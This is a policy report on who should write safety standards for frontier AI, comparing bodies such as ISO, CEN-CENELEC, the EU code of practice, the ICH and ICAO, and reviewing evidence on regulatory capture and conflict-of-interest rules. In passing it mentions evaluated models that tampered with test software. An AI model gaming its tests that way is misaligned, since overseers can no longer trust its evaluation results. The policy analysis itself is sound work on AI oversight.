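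Companies can also break antitrust law when they set ordinary technical standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic pipes in its model electrical code. The proposal lost by four votes. The steel makers argued that their campaign was protected from antitrust claims because state and local governments routinely turned the code into law, but the US Supreme Court disagreed. Members of an AI standards body would have to keep this case in mind whenever they discussed open-weight models, which compete with their own.

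Without federal oversight, the companies therefore lose some legal protection as well as public trust. American courts have sometimes exempted financial self-regulators from antitrust law because the SEC supervised the conduct in question. The Authority would have no such supervisor. If a government set the 5 percent threshold instead, developers who delayed a release would be obeying a rule and wouldn't need an agreement with their competitors. An antitrust exemption could then be limited to test methods and incident warnings, with a ban on discussing prices or release dates.

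Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat reported that Meta argues each company should take responsibility for its own products, with no private or public body in charge. Mark Zuckerberg has said that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. This is true of harms that drive customers away, but it is less convincing for the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim was another company. Meta did sign the White House accord, but this hardly conflicts with its position because the accord asks each company to write its own internal standards.

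If Meta stays out, a voluntary Authority will have no say over its models. Companies can also cooperate without a standards body. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, which would make their 2025 experiment more regular. Such an agreement could improve both companies' tests without giving either one power over a third company.

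### Giving industry a part without the last word

Few of the Authority's critics want to shut companies out of standards work entirely. Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work according to who pays. Neutral funders, not AI companies, would pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools and provide engineers to build them, and organisations with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Any funding agreement would last several years and include access to internal models, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw its money or that access.

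The division is sensible but imperfect, because testing tools also contain judgements. In the earlier example of tampering with test software, a model could pass or fail depending on which attacks counted as successes. A programmer who builds a counting rule into a company-funded tool may therefore decide the result. The people who write the definitions would need to approve such choices, so the public side would still need experts.

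Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a federal regulator set the standards, drawing on industry practice as well as government analysis and independent research. The standards could never fall below a level already set. That would stop companies from weakening a rule later, but it might also make them fight harder against the rule at the start. The regulator would also need some way to drop a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing.

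Existing bodies divide the work in several other ways.

| Body | Who proposes | Who drafts | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its staff and board | Its staff, with advice from committees of member firms | Its board, then usually the SEC | Member firms |
| ISO/IEC | Mostly national standards bodies | Experts whom those bodies nominate | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Experts' employers; members' fees and sales of standards |
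| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | The European Commission, for standards that support the AI Act | Experts from national delegations | National standards bodies; the Commission decides on legal effect | Mostly experts' employers, with some EU funding |
| EU code of practice | The AI Act and the AI Office | Independent chairs and vice-chairs | The Commission and member states judge it; companies choose whether to sign | The Commission; participants give their own time |
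| International Council for Harmonisation | Regulators and industry associations | Joint working groups | Regulators only | Regulators and industry associations |
| ICAO | States, ICAO's own bodies and international organisations | Panels of experts from states and organisations | A council of states | States |

### Standards committees

An employee of a developer can influence an ISO/IEC standard at two levels. She can join the national committee that prepares her country's position, and that committee can nominate her to the international working group that writes the text. The group's experts aim for consensus. National bodies then vote on the draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it.

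No company has a vote of its own, but a multinational can have staff on the committees of several countries. It can also afford to send the same person to meetings for three years, which a university or a charity often can't. Giving each country one vote does little to limit this influence if the people who prepare the votes work for the same few employers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a new initiative, Appia, that aims to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. Whoever writes those criteria will make many of the decisions that the original committee avoided.

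The European committee for AI standards, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, works similarly, but the stakes are higher. The European Commission has asked it for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. If the Commission accepts a finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A committee of technical experts can therefore settle in detail what a vague legal duty means.

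Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee in *Bias baked in* (2025). It found that 55 percent of the 143 members represented companies or consultancies. Members draft the standards and national standards bodies vote on them. Drafters still have a lot of influence without a vote, because a voter who receives a finished technical text can usually only accept it or send it back, and can't easily see which stricter version the drafters discarded. The count doesn't show who wrote which clause, however, and people who build AI systems know which requirements an engineer can meet.

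JTC 21 hasn't been quick either, and missed its original April 2025 deadline. Its current standards are about high-risk uses such as recruitment and medical devices, so the proposed institution couldn't use them to test a frontier model for hacking ability.

### The EU code of practice

The EU chose a different procedure for general-purpose models. The AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice that developers can use to show they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio, wrote the code. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment on successive drafts, and the main developers had separate workshops with the chairs. The final version came out in July 2025, less than a year after the work began.

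The procedure kept developers' employees from drafting the text, but they could still take part in workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that these workshops gave model providers privileged access. Some special access seems unavoidable, because the chairs had to learn from someone how developers test their models. Publishing the companies' written comments with the chairs' replies would have let readers see what changed as a result.

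The code's safety and security chapter still requires developers to define levels of risk, say which they consider acceptable, and explain their reasoning to the AI Office. In the cyber example, the developer would propose the 5 percent threshold. The AI Office can object, but it starts from the company's number. The chapter also requires independent external evaluation in many cases, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. Because there are so few evaluators, the second exception may apply quite often.

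Companies also decide whether to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they have to show in some other way that they comply. The voluntary code works because a compulsory law backs it. The proposed institution could fairly easily copy the code's use of independent chairs, but it would have no such law unless its member states passed one.

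### Medicines and aviation

Drug companies have a more formal place in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which has written common guidelines on testing medicines since 1990. Regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it together with the pharmaceutical industry's associations, and other countries have joined since. Regulators and industry associations nominate experts to a joint working group, which seeks consensus on the technical text. Once the members confirm that consensus, only the regulators adopt the draft guideline, consult the public in their own countries, and adopt the final version after any revisions.

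If the elicitation clause of the cyber standard went through these steps, engineers from several developers and testers from public institutes would argue over whether evaluators should spend $100 or $1,000 per attempt. The engineers would contribute knowledge that the testers don't have. They would do so openly, as industry representatives, so nobody would mistake them for neutral experts. The public institutes alone would decide whether to adopt the result.

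The process is most vulnerable before the vote, while the working group is seeking consensus. If the companies' experts refuse to agree to $1,000, the group may settle on $300 to avoid a deadlock, and the regulators will vote on a text that already contains the compromise. The institution could ask the working group to send the regulators both options, with the evidence for each.

The ICH also depends on regulators that employ large numbers of scientists. The American and European drug authorities can tell when an industry proposal is weak because they have read thousands of applications with the underlying trial data. Even UK AISI is far smaller, and most countries have nothing comparable. Industry associations in the ICH represent hundreds of drug companies with different interests, while the Frontier Model Forum represents a handful of developers. Copying the ICH without strong public-sector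 experts would give industry an equal role in drafting standards and leave no one in government able to challenge its proposals.

Industry has a more limited role in the **International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)**, a UN agency with 193 member states that sets minimum standards for international flights. Panels of experts from states and international organisations develop the technical proposals. Associations of airlines, aircraft manufacturers and pilots join the discussions and supply data, usually as observers. A commission of technical specialists reviews each proposal and asks member states for comments. A council of states then adopts the standard by a two-thirds majority. Member states fund ICAO, so it comes closer than the ICH to the separation of funding and standard-setting that Nguyen and colleagues want.

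ICAO leaves inspecting a new aircraft to the state responsible for its design, which acts through an authority such as the Federal Aviation Administration. ICAO audits whether states have the laws and staff to do their job. An AI body that worked this way would need far fewer elicitation experts than one that tested every model, but it would rely on national testers, which only a few countries have today.

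States can also opt out of an ICAO standard by notifying the organisation that their own rules differ. The United States could use a similar clause to join an AI body without accepting its cyber threshold. In aviation, a country that opts out risks having its aircraft certificates rejected, because other countries need only recognise them if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Governments could apply the same principle to AI and refuse market access to a model that had been through weaker tests. A developer in California would then have a commercial reason to meet the standard even if the United States never adopted it. This would require enough large markets to agree to refuse the developer's model and to have people who could tell a weak test from a good one.

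## Does reliance on industry experts bias decisions?

Nearly every arrangement described so far would bring people with ties to developers close to the proposed institution's decisions. The institution doesn't exist yet, so nobody can measure how those ties would affect it, but researchers have measured bias among patent examiners, government lawyers, pollution auditors and drug researchers. Most of these studies found that ties to industry shift judgements in industry's favour, though one careful study mostly found the opposite. The size of the shift depends heavily on how people earn their pay and get their next job.

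### Four routes to bias

Regulatory capture is the steering of a public body's decisions towards the interests of the industry it oversees. The economic theory of capture dates from a 1971 article by George Stigler, who argued that established companies often want regulation because licences and standards can keep competitors out. Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that officials also need support from consumers and voters, so an industry usually gets only part of what it wants. Mancur Olson had already explained why industry starts with an advantage: a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. If a weak safety standard saves five developers $100 million each and exposes a billion people to expected harm worth $1 each, the public loses twice as much as the companies gain. But each developer will hire lawyers to argue for the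 standard, and hardly anyone else will write a letter opposing it.

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition of capture, which requires that industry influence result in a policy that goes against the public interest. By this definition, a developer that persuades the institution to adopt a better test hasn't captured it. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The AI policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation.

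Reliance on industry experts could bias decisions even if no developer bribes anybody. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who know they lack expertise look for it among the companies that have it. Those companies have a stake in the outcome. In the secondment example, an official has to choose between a test budget of $100 and one of $1,000 of computing power per attempt, and Developer A's model will probably pass only the cheaper test. She might choose $100 because she owns shares in A, because A funds her research, or because she hopes to work there next year. A might have shown her only the results that make the expensive test look pointless. Or she might have spent ten years among engineers who all consider such tests excessive, and would choose $100 even if A offered her nothing. A declaration of interests would reveal the shares and the funding, but probably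 none of the other influences.

### What AI policy experts have seen

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024, mostly with American congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They avoided anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. The table shows the number of interviews in which people named each channel as important.

| Channel of industry influence | Interviews (of 17) |
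|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status: deference to people with technical or social standing | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |
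| Obstructing procedures | 1 |

Interviews can reveal influence that leaves no public record, such as an executive telling a senator over dinner which risks matter, but they can't show how much any channel of influence changed a decision. The interviewers also gave people a list of channels and asked which mattered most, so influence too subtle to notice would score low. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They disagreed about the movement of staff between government and industry, known as the revolving door, but several expected it to matter more once there were regulations to enforce.

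Stigler's worry about incumbents shutting out competitors also seemed less pressing to them. Most of them feared that regulation would be too weak, and only three discussed companies using it against rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competitors in recent decades. Both works predate the plan for a Standards Authority and Cohere's complaint about a "cartel", so the worry may have become more relevant since.

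A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about them. The staffer compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. A safety standard for frontier models consists largely of technical details, so the proposed institution couldn't avoid arguing with developers about subjects the developers know better.

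*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) offers little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies control what regulators know. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, which is a common fear. They used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law.

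This is good news about the most visible channel. But Tran and colleagues counted citations, and a company's most persuasive evidence may be an unpublished internal test result. Their method also misses private meetings, which interviewees often mentioned to Wei and colleagues. Even influence on final rules is hard to measure. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited and then rejected comments from well-resourced groups.

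Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they conclude that AI companies' control of regulation and public narratives seriously threatens the rule of law. None of this AI research compares the same official's decisions with and without a tie to a company, so older industries are a better guide to the size of any bias.

### Hopes of a job

The patent office provides unusually good evidence about how careers affect decisions, because its staff make very many similar ones. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links over a million American patent applications to their examiners and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Within each technical specialty, applications are assigned to examiners roughly at random, so an examiner can't easily choose a favoured firm's best applications.

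Patent examiners who later joined a firm had granted it 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents. An examiner who granted 60 of every 100 applications from other firms, for instance, would grant 68 to 71 of every 100 from her future employer. Grant rates were also 6.2 to 11 percent higher for firms in the future employer's postal district, which is hard to explain by an examiner's admiration for the work of the firm she joined. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were also more lenient toward firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work, but examiners who stayed at the patent office were not. The patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, which suggests that they were worse.

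Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that this pattern doesn't imply explicit deals, since tacit understandings would produce the same data. They also warn against concluding that the government should restrict where examiners work next. The prospect of a better job may attract talented people to the patent office and make them work harder, and the researchers can't weigh that benefit against the leniency in this study.

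The SEC, the American securities regulator, looks quite different. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015) traced 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of them left for private law firms. The researchers tested two predictions. Lawyers who hope to leave should go easy on companies if law firms want people with influence at the SEC, but they should be tough, to build and show off their skills, if the firms want expertise.

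The results mostly fit the second prediction. In cases with monetary damages, lawyers who later joined private firms won larger amounts than their colleagues. The difference was clearest among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of such specialisation had won 28 percent higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings, and the SEC was 7.4 percent more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither tougher nor softer than the rest.

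Some outcomes were weaker, however, when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, or when those firms already employed many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues also couldn't observe which companies the SEC had decided not to charge, and a lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so most discreetly when deciding whom to charge. They didn't study rule-writing either, which would be much of the proposed institution's work.

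Both studies are probably right about their own agencies. A patent examiner decides in correspondence with a single firm, and her supervisor often approves the decision without much scrutiny, so hardly anyone but the firm notices if she is lenient. A trial lawyer wins damages in public, where every potential employer can see the result. Other occupations fall in between. Credit analysts who later joined a company they had rated had given it ratings about a tenth of a standard deviation higher, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary of that research. Studies of bank examiners have tended not to find capture.

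An AI evaluator who writes confidential reports for a developer is closer to the patent examiner, because only the developer knows how demanding she was. If the institution published her findings under her name, being demanding could help her career, since developers also need people who can find flaws before attackers do. But a securities lawyer can choose among dozens of law firms, while an elicitation specialist may have five or six possible employers in industry, so offending one is riskier for her.

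### Shared outlook

A regulator can also favour an industry without wanting anything from it. Hiring the heads of SEC divisions through the revolving door may expose the agency to cultural biases, according to *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), which summarises the argument of Cox and Thomas's *Revolving Elites* (2019). Cox and Thomas call the research on departing SEC enforcement staff inconclusive.

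An article in ProMarket looked for such a bias in the careers of SEC enforcement lawyers. The SEC has long described shareholder lawsuits as an essential supplement to its own enforcement. Yet none of the enforcement lawyers the author identified in 2015 left to bring such suits in the traditional way. None of the enforcement division's senior or middle managers in January 2020 had worked for the lawyers who represent shareholders, and only five of the enforcement lawyers identified in 2019 had experience of such work.

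These counts show who is missing, but not that any case would have ended differently. It would be easy to count an AI body's staff in the same way. If 25 of its 30 technical staff came from frontier developers or from evaluators who work with them, and none had investigated accidents or defended a hospital against hackers, they might all overlook the same things. Experts mentioned deference to technical or social status in seven of their interviews with Wei and colleagues, and one described executives who dismiss outside critics as out of date. A biologist on the staff might defer to a well-known engineer even on biology.

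### Who pays the inspector

The clearest evidence about payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

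Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They left about half under the old system. For the other half they made four changes:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant could not replace the auditor.
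2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common fund, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again, without warning, for a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

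Near the end of the trial, the colleges also measured plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a major air pollutant, while the independent readings showed that 59 percent did. Auditors often reported figures just under the limit, as the table shows.

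| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

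About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

Since the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, they can be confident that the new system caused these effects. They can't say how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

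Like auditors, AI evaluators probably shade their reports for clients who can dismiss them, though the size of the effect may differ. The Gujarat trial had between 34 and 42 audit firms, enough to assign them at random, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on METR. The colleges that rechecked the auditors' readings could also tell which were right, because everyone used the same procedure to measure the same pollutants. In AI, small differences in set-up can change a result, as the safety institutes found in their joint tests, and an evaluator who wanted to please a developer could use them to explain away a biased result. A second test is also less useful if the developer has changed the model since the first, unless the developer is required to keep an unaltered copy.

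### Who pays for the research

Drug companies fund many of the studies that doctors and regulators use to judge their products. A review by Lundh and colleagues (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical research, covered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, so if 50 of 100 other studies reported such results, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions overall. The evidence on reported harms was too imprecise to show whether the two groups differed.

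The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and they were better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A company can also influence a study before it starts, for example by comparing its drug with a low dose of a rival's, and then report the outcome accurately.

The review combined observational comparisons, so sponsorship may not explain the whole gap. Companies might mainly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising. Still, a developer that sponsors an AI evaluation could bias it by choosing the $100 budget, even if it published every result honestly, and an auditor who checked only the calculations would find nothing wrong. AI also lacks some of medicine's safeguards, such as public registration of trials before they begin.

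*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some time worked for a large technology company or received money from one. A grant from ten years ago is weak evidence of dependence today, but the finding supports the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' worry about how far company money has spread through universities.

### When the company's own staff judge safety

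Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to act for the FAA.

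The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months and published its final report in September 2020. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share the test data with the FAA. The committee described several cases where Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about safety concerns and failed to pass them on. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

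The FAA kept the formal power to decide whether to certify the Boeing 737 MAX. But international aviation authorities who reviewed the certification concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS, and took too small a part in checking it, to judge independently whether Boeing's work was adequate.

Investigating a disaster can reveal who knew what, which statistics can't. But it can't show how often delegation leads to bad decisions. The FAA had used company employees in this way for decades, and nobody investigates the aircraft that fly safely. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the international review, which was independent of American party politics, supports the report's main point about the FAA.

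The Boeing case applies to AI better than most. Boeing's simulator result closely resembles Developer A's secret finding that its model succeeds three times as often with a bigger budget. In both examples, the company's staff have the decisive figure and the public body doesn't know to ask for it. AI developers have an even greater advantage than Boeing did. Aviation has had decades to settle how to test an aircraft, and a new airliner takes years to develop, while an AI institution would have only the few weeks before a release to notice the missing test.

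### Could the institution detect its own bias?

Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect favouritism because they had over a million decisions to compare. An international AI body would have very few. If its evaluators passed 60 percent of the models from companies to which they had no ties, a bias about as large as the patent examiners' would raise that to 69 percent for a company that later hires the evaluator. A statistician would need roughly 440 decisions with such a tie and 440 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the body made 20 decisions a year and half involved a tie, collecting them would take 44 years.

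Finding no measurable bias over five years would therefore be almost no evidence of impartiality, since that result would be consistent with no favouritism and also with favouritism as strong as the patent office's. Averages would also miss part of the problem, because one lenient decision about a very dangerous model could do more damage than a hundred about harmless ones.

The body could learn more by looking for bias in its methods than in its verdicts. It could give the same logs to evaluators with and without ties to the developer, and compare their scores before they talk to each other. In the earlier example of models that tampered with test software, the success rate was 2 or 6 percent depending on how evaluators counted. Fifty such judgements from a single evaluation might reveal a pattern that a year of final decisions would not. (Evaluators would know that they were taking part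 in a check, so they might behave better than usual.)

### Rules written without industry knowledge

A body that excluded industry experts could also make bad decisions, although the evidence for this is thinner. No experiment compares rules written with and without industry's help. Some of the best examples come from regulators who had a suitable rule but didn't understand the technology well enough to apply it. Grantmakers at a technology foundation told Wei and colleagues that American officials let companies break long-standing rules online, in some cases for about ten years, because the officials didn't understand what was happening. One of their examples was Facebook letting advertisers target housing advertisements by race.

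Drafters who don't know how developers work can also get a rule's scope wrong. If the re-test rule in the first section covered further training but not new tools, a developer could give its model a tool that made it better at hacking and not have to re-test it. Any engineer who had worked on a frontier model could warn the drafters about this gap, whether or not she owned shares in a developer.

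Excluding developers wouldn't make the remaining advisers neutral. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists other groups that could try to sway a central AI regulator because the technology threatens their income, including universities, lawyers, media companies and the health and finance industries. An expert from a newspaper publisher, for example, might know very little about eliciting a model's capabilities but still have a strong interest in delaying its release.

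The old audit system in Gujarat shows how a requirement can be met on paper without the work being done. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the trial. Many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported for that price. An official who knew what laboratory tests cost would have suspected this from the price alone. An AI standard that requires "independent testing of safeguards" would need someone with similar knowledge to oversee it. If a developer bought such a test for $20,000, an experienced tester would know that the money might pay two specialists for a week or two, and would ask what they had left out.

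## Which rules limit conflicts of interest, and what do they cost in expertise?

A public body can respond to an expert's conflict of interest with anything from asking her to declare it to refusing to work with her. Stricter rules do more to limit developers' influence, but they usually leave the body with fewer people who understand frontier models. How much this loss matters depends on the task, because many people can check a test's statistics but few can tell whether the test revealed everything a model can do.

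### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure is the weakest rule, because the expert keeps whatever interest she declares. It lets others discount her advice if they can see the declaration. International bodies differ on whether to make declarations public, as Tucker and colleagues point out. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, while the IPCC keeps its forms confidential.

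Under the IPCC's (2024) conflict-of-interest policy, its leaders and authors declare their jobs, consultancies, research support, investments and patents, and report changes every year. The IPCC destroys the forms five years after the assessment cycle ends. A committee of the IPCC's elected leaders and two outside lawyers reviews the leaders' forms. Committee members step aside from their own cases but still judge close colleagues.

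In February 2026 the committee reviewed 46 forms and found no conflict (IPCC, 2026). The committee may well be right, but outsiders can't tell an expert who has no conflicts from one who wrote very little on the form. Some committee members had a similar worry in the early years, and the committee asked thirteen of the IPCC's leaders for more detailed forms (IPCC, 2018).

The European Medicines Agency (2024) publishes each expert's declaration and CV, and its committees' minutes show who was excluded from which discussion. The agency runs its own checks, but publication also lets journalists and rival companies spot omissions. An AI body could do the same, though some engineers might not want their shareholdings made public.

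Recusal goes further by excluding the expert from particular decisions. In medicine, little expertise is often lost, because a doctor who runs a company's trial of a heart drug can still assess cancer drugs. Since May 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has kept recused experts out of the discussion as well as the vote, according to its *Revision of EMA Policy 0044* (2025). This is sensible, because a persuasive expert can change other people's votes during the discussion.

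The EMA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules after losing in court. In July 2020 the European Commission refused to authorise Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence, after a negative opinion from the EMA. The manufacturer complained that an expert the EMA had consulted had a conflict of interest. The central issue was experts' work for companies with rival products, according to the headnote in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-291/22 P / Judgment*. In March 2024 the EU's highest court annulled the refusal. The manufacturer didn't have to prove that the expert was actually biased, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024). The court also found that the EMA had consulted the wrong kind of expert group. Under the tightened rules, an expert with a current interest in one medicine must stay out of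 decisions on every medicine for the same condition.

Applied to AI, this rule would exclude much more expertise. Medicines for alcohol dependence don't compete with medicines for asthma, but nearly all frontier models compete with one another. Employees of Developer A and Developer B would have to stay out of decisions on each other's models. Recusal also fails for general rules. Every developer has a stake in whether evaluators may spend $100 or $1,000 per attempt, so if everyone with a stake stepped aside, nobody from a developer could take part.

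### Caps on seats and advice without a vote

Some rules cap how many panel members may have financial ties. The *Society of Surgical Oncology Consensus Statement* on genetic tests for melanoma came from a panel on which up to 49 percent of members could have certain financial relationships with affected companies. The chairs could have none from six months before their appointment until a year after publication.

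On a panel of 15, a 49 percent cap on members with industry ties allows seven of them. If they vote together, they need only one of the other eight members for a majority. With a limit of three, they would need five of the other twelve. Either cap stops them from outvoting everyone else, but they can still persuade the other members, which is easy if they are the only ones who understand a clause.

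The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) lets some experts with conflicts of interest take part without a vote. Its working groups decide how strong the evidence is that a substance causes cancer. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* notes that the best-qualified experts often have industry funding, but that appointing them can damage confidence in the result. IARC therefore created the role of "invited specialist". Invited specialists contribute their knowledge but may not chair a meeting, draft text that summarises or interprets cancer data, or help develop the conclusions, according to slides from OEHHA, California's environmental health agency.

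IARC's *List of Participants* (2018) names the 21 members and two invited specialists the agency convened that November to revise its working rules. One of the specialists, Paul White of Health Canada, co-chaired a technical committee at a scientific institute. The other, Jack Siemiatycki of the University of Montreal, was an expert witness for a plaintiff suing a company in an American case over talcum powder and ovarian cancer. A rule that applied only to company employees would not have covered his tie.

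Company representatives can also attend IARC meetings as observers, who may speak only when the chair invites them. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, objects that IARC relegates experts from outside academia and research institutes to this role. The objection is too broad, since the 21 members in 2018 included staff of the US Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. But the Council is right that a company chemist may know things nobody else at the meeting does, and a chair unaware of this won't think to call on her.

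The EMA's equivalent is the "expert witness". If only a few people have the necessary knowledge and their interests would normally exclude them, the agency can take written or spoken evidence from them. They attend the meeting only while the company is present and can question them, and leave before the committee deliberates. The EU's food safety authority allowed more involvement in *Public health aspects of Vibrio spp. related to the consumption of seafood*, a report on bacteria. It gave one expert a waiver to join the discussions and drafting, but not to chair the group or act as its rapporteur.

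The EMA's version looks safer for an AI body. An engineer from Developer A could explain how A's model recovers from a failed command, answer questions, and then leave. She would lose her vote and her influence over the wording. She could still withhold information, so the people questioning her would need to understand elicitation.

### Divestment and cooling-off periods

Divestment removes a financial interest altogether. The best example in AI is Ian Hogarth, an investor who in June 2023 became the first chair of what is now UK AISI. He owned stakes in several AI companies, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) describes what he did with them.

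He sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold them at their June 2023 value rather than their value on the day of the sale, so he did not profit from any rise after his appointment. He kept his shares in Stability AI, which makes image generators, but arranged not to profit from them personally. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department considered it outside the institute's scope. That was a wise precaution, since Anthropic now pays Faculty for outside evaluation work.

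Hogarth remained a partner in the investment firm Plural, so he also agreed not to pass on confidential information. He agreed to step aside from Plural's decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope, and from government purchases involving companies in which he had an interest. Divestment alone would not have removed those conflicts, and it doesn't change a person's friendships or hopes of a job. The register lists the companies but not the sums, so readers can't tell how much he gave up.

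An institution could probably ask this of one wealthy chair more easily than of 30 engineers. The engineer in the earlier secondment example would have to sell $800,000 in shares and forfeit another $800,000 she hadn't yet earned. Fixing the price on the day she joined would make the offer even less attractive if the company were growing quickly.

Cooling-off periods deal with loyalties that remain after a job ends. For three years after leaving a pharmaceutical company, an ordinary EMA committee member may not work on that company's products. Someone who advised the company on a single medicine must avoid only that medicine. People with either past tie can't chair a scientific committee. A former shareholder faces no restriction after selling her shares. This difference is reasonable because the sale ends her financial interest, while a former employee may still want her old team to succeed.

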